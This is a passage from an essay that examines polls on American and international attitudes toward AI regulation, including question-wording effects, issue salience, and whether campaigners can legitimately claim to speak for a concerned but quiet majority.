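That figure ignores the employees who said nothing, which can make it far too high. Suppose she knows of ten employees who had the same chance to speak, and nine of them kept quiet. Each was slightly more likely to keep quiet if the rules aren't needed (95 percent) than if they are (80 percent). If the ten decided independently, she should put the chance that the rules are needed at about 46 percent, a little lower than where she began. How much one witness should change her mind depends on how many others could have spoken and didn't.

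Calculations like these apply only to testimony. If the investor gives her a good study of what safety rules cost, she can ask other economists to check it, and the study is no worse because he paid for it. Likewise, a flawed argument from the employee is still flawed even though the employee lost shares.

People's motives are even weaker evidence of a group's right to influence the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against inferring that a cause is good because people organize for it, since somebody who supports a war might join a peace march to hear the singers. A sincere group can still be a faction in Madison's sense if its plans would violate other people's rights, while a selfish group can ask for something that harms nobody. Both have a right to be heard, but their motives don't give either of them a mandate.

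## How much the public cares about AI, and how that is measured

Polls can help show how many people share campaigners' concern about AI, but the results depend enormously on the question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026), a report for the polling center AP-NORC, found that about 8 in 10 Americans think the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control. Yet in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a monthly record of what Americans consider the country's biggest problem, 1 percent named computers and technology in October 2026. Both figures can be right, since the first includes everyone who thinks the issue matters and the second includes only those who put it ahead of nearly everything else.

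### Picking a side

Some poll questions measure only which side people are on. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12 percent want less, with majorities in both parties. Someone who has campaigned for years counts the same in these figures as someone who first thought about AI rules when answering the question.

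Asking people to agree or disagree with a single statement can mislead even about which side they favor, because many people tend to agree with whatever they are shown. In a 1981 book, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser described an experiment in which about 60 percent of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. About 57 percent of a similar group agreed with the opposite statement. Advocates on either side of the AI dispute could use this kind of question to show majority support for their position.

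It's safer for a poll to offer respondents all the possible answers. Three pollsters did this when they asked about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center published its results in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Blue Rose Research in *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026). The Los Angeles Times reported AP-NORC's results in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

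| Pollster | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research | Early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported |

AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults, according to *ABD'de yaşayanların büyük bir kısmı yapay zekanın 'çok hızlı' geliştiğini düşünüyor*, a report on the poll in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet. The three polls' "too fast" figures are fairly close, but hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll is unsure, and four times as many people say "too slow" as in the other two. Some people who don't know may pick an answer when a poll doesn't offer "don't know" as an option, although opinion could also have changed since February.

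### Answers made up on the spot

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse raised a more basic worry, that many survey answers may not reflect stable opinions. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

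One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958, which suggests that people weren't changing their minds gradually. Converse concluded that a small group had firm opinions on this question and everyone else answered more or less at random.

Suppose a share s of the public has a firm view and the rest toss a coin each time. The share who take the same side twice is then:

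s + (1 − s)/2

This equals 13/20 when s is 0.3, so only 30 percent of people would have real opinions. Even if all of them were on the same side, the poll would show only 65 percent on that side, because the other 70 percent, answering at random, would split evenly. Random answers pull results towards the middle, so they can't produce a result as lopsided as Navigator's 66 to 12.

People who make up an answer may base it on the wording of the question or that morning's news rather than choosing at random. In a survey around Cincinnati in the late 1970s, researchers asked whether Congress should repeal the "1975 Public Affairs Act", which did not exist, and about a third of people gave an opinion. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people have a mixture of thoughts for and against something and answer from whichever comes to mind first. On this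 account, their answers reflect thoughts they really have, but a different question might have brought others to mind.

Blue Rose Research's slides may show how a question's wording affects answers about AI. When asked about the long-term impact of AI on society, 18 percent of people were optimistic, 39 percent were pessimistic and 29 percent weren't sure. When asked about "the future development" of AI, 44 percent were optimistic and 41 percent were pessimistic. The slide omits some of the answers to the first question, which may have had a neutral option. Still, the share of optimists was more than twice as large on the second question, while the share of pessimists was about the same, which suggests that a lot of optimism about AI is loosely held.

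Converse's critics thought he underestimated the public. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the instability Converse had found in people's answers, and later researchers found that people's views looked much steadier when several questions on the same subject were averaged. This is a good reason not to rely on any single AI poll, and also a reason to take the public's general lean towards caution seriously, since pollsters keep finding it with different wordings.

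Steady poll totals are weaker evidence of settled opinion than they look, because people answering at random would produce them too. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. But from 2023 to 2026, concern rose from 46 to 56 percent among Democrats and fell from 59 to 49 percent among Republicans.

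Random answers can't explain that. Some people may be following their party's politicians, especially now that a Republican president opposes slowing AI down. If so, they might change back just as easily.

### Saying how strongly you feel

Pollsters try to measure how strongly people feel by using scales that run from mild to strong. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 63 percent of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks "very serious" in September 2026.

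A scale that runs in both directions is more useful because it lets readers compare the two sides. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 that used one. In that poll, 57 percent thought AI was bad for society, including 17 percent who called it extremely bad, while 42 percent thought it was good, including only 2 percent who called it extremely good. About three in ten of those who thought AI was bad chose the strongest answer, compared with about one in twenty of those who thought it was good.

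On the broad question of whether AI is good or bad, the larger side also seems to feel more strongly, so this isn't Dahl's hard case. That doesn't settle any particular policy, since someone can think AI is extremely bad for society and still oppose a licensing law.

Kendall and Carey's doubts about such scales still apply, because one person's "extremely" may be another's "somewhat". When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adult citizens tick every word that described their feelings about advances in AI, more chose "cautious" (54 percent) than "concerned" (47 percent). Many people in the majorities in other polls may feel closer to caution than alarm.

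Regular use of AI doesn't show that people's worries about it are shallow. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that nearly half of Americans viewed AI favorably and even more used it every week. People who drive every day can still want speed limits, and somebody who plans her budget with a chatbot can want safety tests for the most powerful systems.

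### Rating, ranking and naming problems

AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several government priorities for AI. About 8 in 10 rated human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and 45 percent gave it to competing with China. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals, so a person could call all of them extremely important.

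Priority lists are a more demanding measure because respondents have to choose among issues. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026), a Navigator report, found that 16 percent of Americans named AI as a policy priority for the president and Congress in September 2026. That was more than double the share in December, but far below the shares for jobs and the cost of living. Since Pew's measure of concern hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, AI seems to have become more salient without many more people becoming worried about it.

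Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, and found that it had risen more than any other issue over the past year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* emphasized that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion, but 28 issues still ranked above it. Ranks also depend on how the pollster divides the list. If a list has separate entries for inflation, wages, taxes and rent, AI will rank lower than on a list with one entry for "the economy", even if people's priorities are the same.

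In July 2026, Gallup (2026) telephoned 1,200 adults and asked them an open question, with no list of answers to choose from: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The most common answers were the government and poor leadership (28 percent), immigration (12 percent), and the economy in general and the cost of living (11 percent each). "Advancement of computers/technology" got less than half a percent, or fewer than six people.

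Gallup's reading for technology was 1 percent in August, September and October. Because the margin of error is 4 points, the difference from July alone is very weak evidence of a rise, though three months in a row at 1 percent is slightly stronger. Napolitan News Service (2026) also asked 2,000 registered voters an open question in May, and voters in both parties named the economy most often.

Gallup's category is an imperfect measure of concern about AI. It may miss a worker who expects a machine to take her job but answers "unemployment", or someone who blames data centers for his electricity bill but answers "the cost of living". It may also include people who complain about technology but have phones or social media in mind.

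### The same hundred people

Gallup's totals for July add up to 133 percent, so people gave about one and a third answers each, and the results mostly leave out anything they would have put third or fourth. Suppose that among 100 people, one thinks AI is the country's biggest problem and 16 others put it fourth, after prices, health care and immigration. Suppose also that 80 of the 100 think it's very important to keep AI under human control. With the same opinions, about 1 percent would name AI in response to Gallup's question, 17 percent would pick it from a list that let everyone choose four issues, and 80 percent would rate human control of AI as very important.

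Reading out an option also brings it to mind. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested this in a 1987 experiment using a question like Gallup's about the most important problem. When people answered in their own words, only about 2 percent named energy shortages, the quality of public schools, abortion or pollution. When a second group heard those four as options but could still name anything else, about 60 percent chose one of the four.

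The open question might therefore miss issues that people care about but don't happen to think of, while a list can promote issues they would never have mentioned. For a politician, the open question is probably a better guide to what voters will have in mind unprompted, and the list is probably a better guide to what they might care about after a campaign full of advertisements about AI.

Gallup's question is a poor guide to single-issue voters, though. In July, guns were below half a percent and abortion was at 1 percent, although they are two of the best-known single issues in American politics. This fits Wlezien's distinction between importance and problems, since a gun owner who is satisfied with the law has no problem to report. So AI's 1 percent doesn't show that few people would vote on it.

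Jon Krosnick looked for such people more directly by asking how important an issue was to them personally. In *Government Policy and Citizen Passion* (1990), he argued that the American public is made up of many small issue publics, each consisting of people who care about a particular issue. People who consider an issue very important personally have opinions on it that are harder to change, see bigger differences between the candidates on it, and give it more weight when choosing between them. This fits Converse's finding, since a question could get stable answers from its issue public and unstable ones from everyone else.

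An issue public can differ greatly in size from the share of people who name the issue in an open-ended poll question. Krosnick and his colleagues found in 2020 that 25 percent of Americans considered global warming extremely important to them personally, while the environment and climate together got 1 percent in Gallup's July 2026 poll. The difference in years can't account for most of the gap. AI's issue public could also be much bigger than 1 percent. To estimate it, a pollster would have to ask Krosnick's question about AI, and ideally interview the same people a year later to see whether their opinions had lasted.

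### What people are worried about

Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he also mentioned *The Terminator*. A pollster with a list of worries could count him as worried about both job loss and loss of control, though he said he couldn't do anything about where AI was going.

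Many people worry about AI's effect on jobs, but they are more likely to expect others to lose work than to fear for their own jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years and 5 percent expected more. But Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?* found that in November 2025 only 12 percent of employed voters were extremely concerned about losing their own jobs because of AI, and 29 percent weren't concerned at all. Similarly, respondents to the ABC poll were evenly divided about whether AI was good or bad for them personally, but most thought it was bad for society. At least for now, concern about AI seems to be driven more by people's beliefs than by their own interests.

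Mentioning AI in a poll question can also raise the level of concern people report. When Blue Rose Research asked people whether they were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, 56 percent said they were. When it left out the reason, 52 percent did. Losing a job because of AI is one way of losing a job, so the first figure shouldn't be higher. The difference is small, but it suggests that some people worry about AI and their jobs mostly when a pollster brings it up.

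In the ABC poll, 73 percent of people said there was a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. The share was 65 percent for the elimination of many jobs, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54 percent for greater inequality and 33 percent for human extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worried about people using them to harm others.

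Some worries are about everyday life. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in education. Blue Rose Research found that 79 percent were concerned that young people entering the workforce would have fewer opportunities. In a survey of 1,330 adults described by the Miami Herald, more people expected AI to have bad effects than good ones on household utility costs and mental health, while 57 percent expected it to help medical research.

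Patients may still want a doctor in charge. Pew's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60 percent of adults were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, although people were fairly open to it for translation and paperwork.

Data centers raise concerns separate from those about AI itself. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) describes a Quinnipiac poll in which nearly three-quarters of voters opposed building a data center in their community, including 55 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats. The pollster's analyst mentioned the environment, noise and energy use.

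Very few people mention AI catastrophe unprompted. In October, 1 percent of Americans gave Gallup an answer that it put in its technology category. Probably not all of them meant AI catastrophe, though Gallup may have put a few such answers under "other". When the ABC pollsters asked about extinction directly, a third of people called it a high risk.

Gallup's question can understate concern about AI catastrophe, because respondents have to weigh it against every other national problem. An open question about AI alone is fairer. In 2025 Pew asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why, and the most common answer, given by 27 percent, was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Campaigners who warn of extinction can therefore say that many people take the risk seriously when asked about it, but not that extinction is what most people have in mind when they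 say AI worries them.

### Safety or speed

A forced trade-off question makes people choose between two things they may want. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 73 percent thought it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* also reports that 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, 13 percent thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. The voters Fox polled preferred a careful approach to a rapid one by about 80 percent to 20.

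Asking people to choose between AI safety and faster progress comes closer to measuring intensity than a rating does, because choosing safety means giving something up. But the loss would fall on the country as a whole, and respondents aren't told how large it would be. Someone might accept a six-month delay for better safety tests but not falling five years behind China.

Quinnipiac asked people which of two hypothetical congressional candidates they would be more likely to vote for, and about seven in ten chose the one who supported stricter guardrails for AI. But the candidates differed only on AI, so the answers are very weak evidence of how many votes the issue would change in a real election.

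### Britain and other countries

British surveys show a similar gap between wanting rules and treating them as a priority. In late 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 people in the United Kingdom. Seventy-two percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent about two years earlier. The answers show that people would welcome rules, but not whether they would rank them above cutting hospital waiting lists.

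Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with a median of 34 percent across the 25 countries and 16 percent in South Korea.

But people can worry about AI without considering it a leading political issue. In 2025, Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that the economy came first globally, while Americans put politics first. Americans could therefore be among the people most concerned about AI and still name something else as their country's most important problem.

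### Who pays and who writes the questions

AP-NORC (2026) names the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, as the funders of its May 2026 poll. Pew's main funder is the Pew Charitable Trusts. News organizations sponsor the Reuters, ABC, CBS and Fox polls, and Fox hires one Democratic and one Republican firm to run its surveys together.

Other polls come from organizations that take a side. Navigator advises progressives on what to say to voters, and Blue Rose Research works for Democrats. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. Its stated margin of error of 2.2 points covers random sampling error, but not the effect of question wording.

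ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, criticized the Blue Rose slides in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026). One question offered a choice between help for workers who lose their jobs, "even if that means limiting the amount that American tech companies can profit", and incentives for companies to innovate, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. ITIF called this a false choice. It also objected that the slides included a test of an advertisement claiming that AI would eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years, and a measure of how much support such videos won for Democrats.

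These are fair complaints about the question and the advertisement. ITIF also charges that emotional language about a "rigged" economy primed people before they answered, but that complaint is weaker. The slides date the "rigged" question to December 2025 and the worker question to March 2026, so the order of the slides isn't the order in which people saw the questions. ITIF was selective too. It accused Blue Rose Research of burying the finding that 44 percent were optimistic about AI, but didn't mention the other question, on which only 18 percent were optimistic.

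The loaded wording didn't produce an unusually large majority, either. The workers' option won by 58 percent to 20, with 22 percent unsure. Among people who chose a side, 74 percent picked the workers' option, compared with 76 percent who picked safety in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and about 80 percent who picked caution in Fox's. Of the three pollsters who asked whether AI was moving too fast, Blue Rose Research also found the smallest share who said it was.

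Choosing which result to publicize can matter as much as the wording. CBS found that most Americans thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China, but also that people wanted development to slow down. An AI company and a campaign for stricter rules could each accurately quote the result that suited them. To find out how much the wording matters, a pollster would have to ask one random half of a sample the industry's version of a question and the other half the campaigners' version, as Schuman and Presser did with questions about crime.

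## Whether activists can speak for a concerned but quiet majority

Campaigners who quote a poll usually want lawmakers to see them as speaking for a latent majority, meaning a majority of the public that leans one way on an issue but has not organized or voted on it. The people in that majority haven't asked anyone to speak for them, and most will never write to a politician about AI.

### Opinions people might come to have

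The political scientist V. O. Key argued in *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961) that politicians worry a great deal about latent opinion, the views people might form later if the government did something they disliked or something went wrong. A senator who votes against safety tests for AI systems may hear no complaints this year, but she may hear from many voters if a system that would have failed those tests later shuts down a hospital network.

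In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that legislators consider the "potential preferences" of inattentive voters as well as the actual preferences of attentive ones. In his account, inattentive voters become a threat to their representative when they notice an effect on their lives, connect it to something the government did, and can find out that the representative helped to do it. This is more likely if a rival candidate has a reason to tell them.

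Some effects of AI policy would be much easier to trace than others. Voters could probably connect a hospital shutdown to a vote against testing, and they would certainly blame a pause in AI development for a recession that began a month later. A legislator who cares only about potential preferences will therefore give too little weight to losses that nobody can trace, such as the harm to patients when a pause delays their treatment.

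In Key's and Arnold's accounts, quiet voters can have influence without a spokesperson, because politicians try to guess what would upset them. But activists and industry lobbyists can both offer to help politicians guess, and both can claim that voters would agree with them if they knew more.

### Claiming to speak for others

The singer Bono once said that he represented Africans who had no voice, and admitted that they hadn't asked him to. The political theorist Michael Saward developed a way to analyze statements like this in *The Representative Claim* (2010). He treats representation as something people claim, whether or not anyone elected them. The person making the claim tells an audience that someone, or some group, stands for other people, and portrays those people in a way that may not match who they are.

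In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute quoted its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human. The figure appears to include everyone except the 5 percent who, in a poll the institute had just paid for, wanted such AI developed as quickly as possible. But Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, put 16 percent in a group that wanted superhuman AI developed either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes, so about 11 percent were content with normal business processes. Another 16 percent had ambiguous views. The poll supports the narrower claim that 64 percent of Americans wanted to wait until superhuman AI was proven safe or never build it.

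Laura Montanaro argued in *The Democratic Legitimacy of Self-Appointed Representatives* (2012) that unelected people can be legitimate representatives, depending on whether the people whose interests are at stake can authorize them and hold them to account. She also distinguished the people a group claims to speak for from the people it answers to, who may be its donors.

These theories suggest four questions for anyone who claims to speak for a quiet majority:

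1. Does the majority lean the same way as the speaker?
2. Does it support the particular thing the speaker is asking for?
3. Would it still support that after hearing about the costs and the other side's arguments?
4. Can it disown a speaker who gets it wrong?

### From a general lean to a particular demand

Campaigners for AI rules don't face Dahl's hard case, because most people lean toward their view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 percent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. But the Los Angeles Times reports that about three-quarters of Democrats think AI is developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

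The activists' opponents in the AI industry are also an intense minority. Suppose that among 100 citizens, ten activists support safety rules and care 3 units each, sixty others support them and care 1 unit each, five people in the industry oppose them and care 10 units each, and the rest don't mind either way. The rules win whether we count votes (70 to 5) or add up how much people care (90 units to 50).

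Suppose the activists ask for a pause instead, and forty of the sixty mild supporters think that goes too far. If nobody's strength of feeling changes, the pause loses by 45 votes to 30, and by 90 units to 50. The activists have gone from leading a majority to being an intense minority just by changing what they ask for.

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors stricter AI rules, reports a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters compared three policies two at a time. A temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17. But mandatory safety standards beat the same ban by 66 percent to 21, and beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8. So at least 42 percent of voters chose the ban over no regulation but didn't choose it over safety standards. A campaigner for a pause could accurately quote the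 63 percent, and an opponent could accurately quote the 21 percent.

Voters treated data centers similarly. When the only alternative was a data center with no AI rules, 57 percent wanted to keep it out of their area, compared with 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules and protections for workers. Activists who organize against a local data center may have most of their neighbors' support only until someone offers a compromise.

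The Bryson Gillette poll found much more support for stopping. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. But respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, including conflicting ones. Among those who worked in AI, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, but 52 percent supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both. The pause wasn't among the three most popular approaches in the whole sample.

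The Future of Life Institute called the results a "clear mandate" for caution. The results are good evidence of which way people lean, but caution isn't a policy anyone could carry out.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing AI development until guardrails were in place and banning superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent of voters supported this and 25 percent opposed it in a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group. The same month, Public First asked Americans a two-sided question for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted to continue and 22 percent didn't know.

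| Demand | Alternative offered | Pollster and date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause until guardrails exist, and ban superintelligence | Oppose the proposal | Data for Progress, September 2026 | 68% | 25% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | No regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% | 17% |
| Pause to reduce risks | Continue development | Public First for Politico, September 2026 | 48% | 31% |
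| Temporary ban on more powerful systems | Mandatory safety standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% | 66% |

The lower support in the Politico poll may come partly from its wording. According to *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the poll, the question paired a pause with the claim that AI was already advanced enough, and continued development with the claim that it would bring great benefits for humanity. Politico asked the same question in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, and between 45 and 51 percent chose the pause in each country. Even among Americans who had voted for Donald Trump, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent wanted to continue.

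In the United States, 16 percent of Trump voters and 13 percent of Kamala Harris voters said they didn't know, compared with 22 percent of people overall. People who voted for neither must have been much less sure, and many of them probably didn't vote at all. The quietest Americans, whom some campaigners claim to speak for, are often undecided.

Demands for something like licensing get more support than demands for a pause. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 65 percent wanted companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, and 22 percent preferred voluntary review. When the question compared the process to the one for new drugs, 68 percent chose formal review and 20 percent chose lighter oversight. Neither question covered a licence to build a system, which some campaigners want.

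The survey is less helpful on liability, meaning whether developers should have to pay for harm their systems cause. Only 8 percent chose the "no regulation" option, which made users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. But that option also removed every safety requirement, so voters could have rejected it without having a view on who should pay. Support for an international treaty is also uncertain. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently.

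### Hearing the other side

Campaigners often say that support for their demands would grow if people knew more. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tried to find out what informed people would want. It gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against several AI proposals. Experts on both sides had reviewed the material beforehand. One proposal would require government tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as health care, hiring and criminal justice.

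According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), between 59 and 69 percent of respondents found each argument against such rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. Between 77 and 84 percent found each argument in favor convincing, so at least 36 percent must have found both arguments convincing in any opposing pair. After evaluating the arguments, 79 percent wanted the tests, almost the same as the 81 percent in a similar 2024 survey.

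This is decent evidence that support for testing survives counterarguments. But the researchers didn't report what people thought before reading the material, so it's unclear how many changed their minds. The proposal also had little to do with superintelligence. Support for a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control was 74 percent after respondents read the arguments, down from 81 percent in 2024.

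The AI Policy Institute says that its central questions included the counterargument. But its *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the exact wording, shows no arguments for either side in the three choices between safety standards, a ban and no regulation. On other questions that did include critics' arguments, 59 percent supported government testing for national security risks, 65 percent supported a formal safety review, and 55 percent supported shared international standards. These figures are lower than the 78 percent who chose standards over no regulation, but the proposals were different too, so the arguments may not explain the gap.

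An older poll gives some idea of how much a short counterargument affects support. In April 2023, soon after an open letter called for a six-month pause, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, told Americans that some technology leaders had signed it and others disagreed. It estimated that 51 percent supported a pause and 25 percent opposed one. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent support with three other wordings, including 60 percent with one that also mentioned opposition. A sentence about the other side evidently didn't eliminate support for a pause in 2023, but opponents in a real campaign would have months to make their case.

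None of these questions mentioned what people would give up under a pause. Bryson Gillette did ask about benefits, and 83 percent said that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. Since 64 percent supported a pause, at least 47 percent must have held both views. They might still prefer a pause to those benefits, but nobody asked them to choose.

A deliberative poll comes closer to this kind of choice. Researchers survey a random sample of people, bring them together to discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again. Opinions can change a lot between the two surveys. In America in One Room, a 2019 event with about 500 voters, the share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to come legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. An activist who claimed to speak for those Republicans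 at the start of the weekend would no longer have represented about half of them by the end.

In 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta ran a deliberative poll on AI with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants discussed how chatbots should behave, so their answers don't show whether support for a pause would last.

### The example of factory farming

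Animal advocates have already learned that support for a drastic policy in surveys can be misleading. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a research group, reported that 49 percent of American adults with an opinion supported a ban on factory farming and 47 percent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Yet very few Americans are vegetarians, and 97 percent of respondents to the same survey agreed that eating meat was a personal choice. Some advocates took the results as a reason to make bolder demands.

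The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Susan Murray repeated the slaughterhouse question and got a similar result. They then asked supporters whether they had realized they couldn't eat meat without slaughterhouses. More than a quarter said they hadn't, and excluding them lowered support from 47 to 34 percent.

In 2022 researchers asked about 2,700 Americans a more careful version of the question. They defined a slaughterhouse, gave an argument on each side and asked people to explain their answers. Sixteen percent supported a ban and 68 percent opposed it. The new survey differed from the earlier ones in several ways at once, so the drop in support can't all be attributed to the arguments.

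Norwood and Logan Britton tested the effect of personal sacrifice more directly by adding the words "and will stop eating meat" to the statement shown to some people. By one informal count of their data, agreement fell from 26 to 18 percent, and disagreement rose from 37 to 58 percent. In a 2022 Swiss referendum, about 37 percent of voters supported a ban on factory farming.

People who favor an AI pause can reasonably reply that respondents would give up much less under a pause. Banning slaughterhouses would change what they eat, but they could keep using their current chatbots if companies stopped building more powerful systems. Respondents may also be embarrassed to defend factory farming to a pollster, and they have less reason to be embarrassed about defending AI. Both differences suggest that support for a pause is less inflated than support for closing slaughterhouses.

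A pause would still have drawbacks, though they are harder to picture than an empty plate. It might delay medical treatments or shrink retirement savings invested in technology companies. A pollster could copy Britton and Norwood's method by asking half a sample about a pause and the other half about a pause that meant waiting five more years for some new cancer drugs. The AI Policy Institute's results suggest that campaigners for a pause have a more immediate problem, because most voters preferred safety standards to a ban even though the question mentioned no drawbacks.

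### When the public cares about something else

If people start to care more about AI, they may not care about the things activists want them to. Leicht warns in *Seductive Salience* that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians attach it to causes they already support, such as fighting big companies, saving jobs or protecting children. He expects voters who worry about AI's effect on work to blame it for unemployment, whatever the real cause. AI policy would then depend more on the state of the economy than on what AI systems can do.

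Leicht's main example is the interest that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have taken in AI safety, which safety campaigners might count as a success. He thinks these politicians would have turned against AI companies anyway, because they see powerful corporations in general as a threat. He also thinks the proposal they produced is too crude to make anyone safer, and he believes that a badly designed law on the most powerful systems could do more harm than no law.

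He also points to the campaigns against proposals in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Artists in Nashville and people who fear human extinction both opposed the proposals, which failed. Those campaigners had a good claim to speak for the public, since only 16 percent of voters in the AI Policy Institute survey would bar states from regulating AI. But the coalition's members agreed mainly on what they opposed, and they now disagree about what should happen next.

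A test of campaign messages supports part of Leicht's argument. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,063 Americans 15 random sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a list of 18, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling message in each set. Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk, such as human extinction, came last. The method only compares messages with each other, so the last-place result doesn't mean people reject the danger.

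Trippenbach and colleagues drew a different lesson than Leicht did. They want campaigners to talk about everyday worries, because a public that cares about AI for any reason will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. This might well get laws passed, but it weakens the campaigners' claim to represent the public, because a mother who signs a petition about chatbots and children hasn't asked for limits on how companies train their most powerful systems.

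The best answer to Leicht is that people can want action on AI even if they rank other issues higher. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84 percent agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address, including 87 percent of Democrats and 82 percent of Republicans. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority to explain why. The most common reason, given by 36 percent, was that other things mattered more, while only 23 percent said that AI wouldn't cause extinction. Many people who put climate change first might be happy for others to work on AI.

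Members of a coalition don't need to share the same reasons. A nurse who worries about faulty diagnoses and a scientist who worries about biological weapons could both support a law that requires independent tests before release, and neither would be misrepresenting the other. This works only if the law gives both of them what they want. Tests for biological weapons wouldn't help a truck driver who fears for his job, and neither would a ban on systems more powerful than today's, because today's systems can already drive trucks. "Control" is popular partly because it can mean all these things. Campaigners can fairly tell a legislator that most people want more control over AI, but she can't work out from that alone which bill to vote for.

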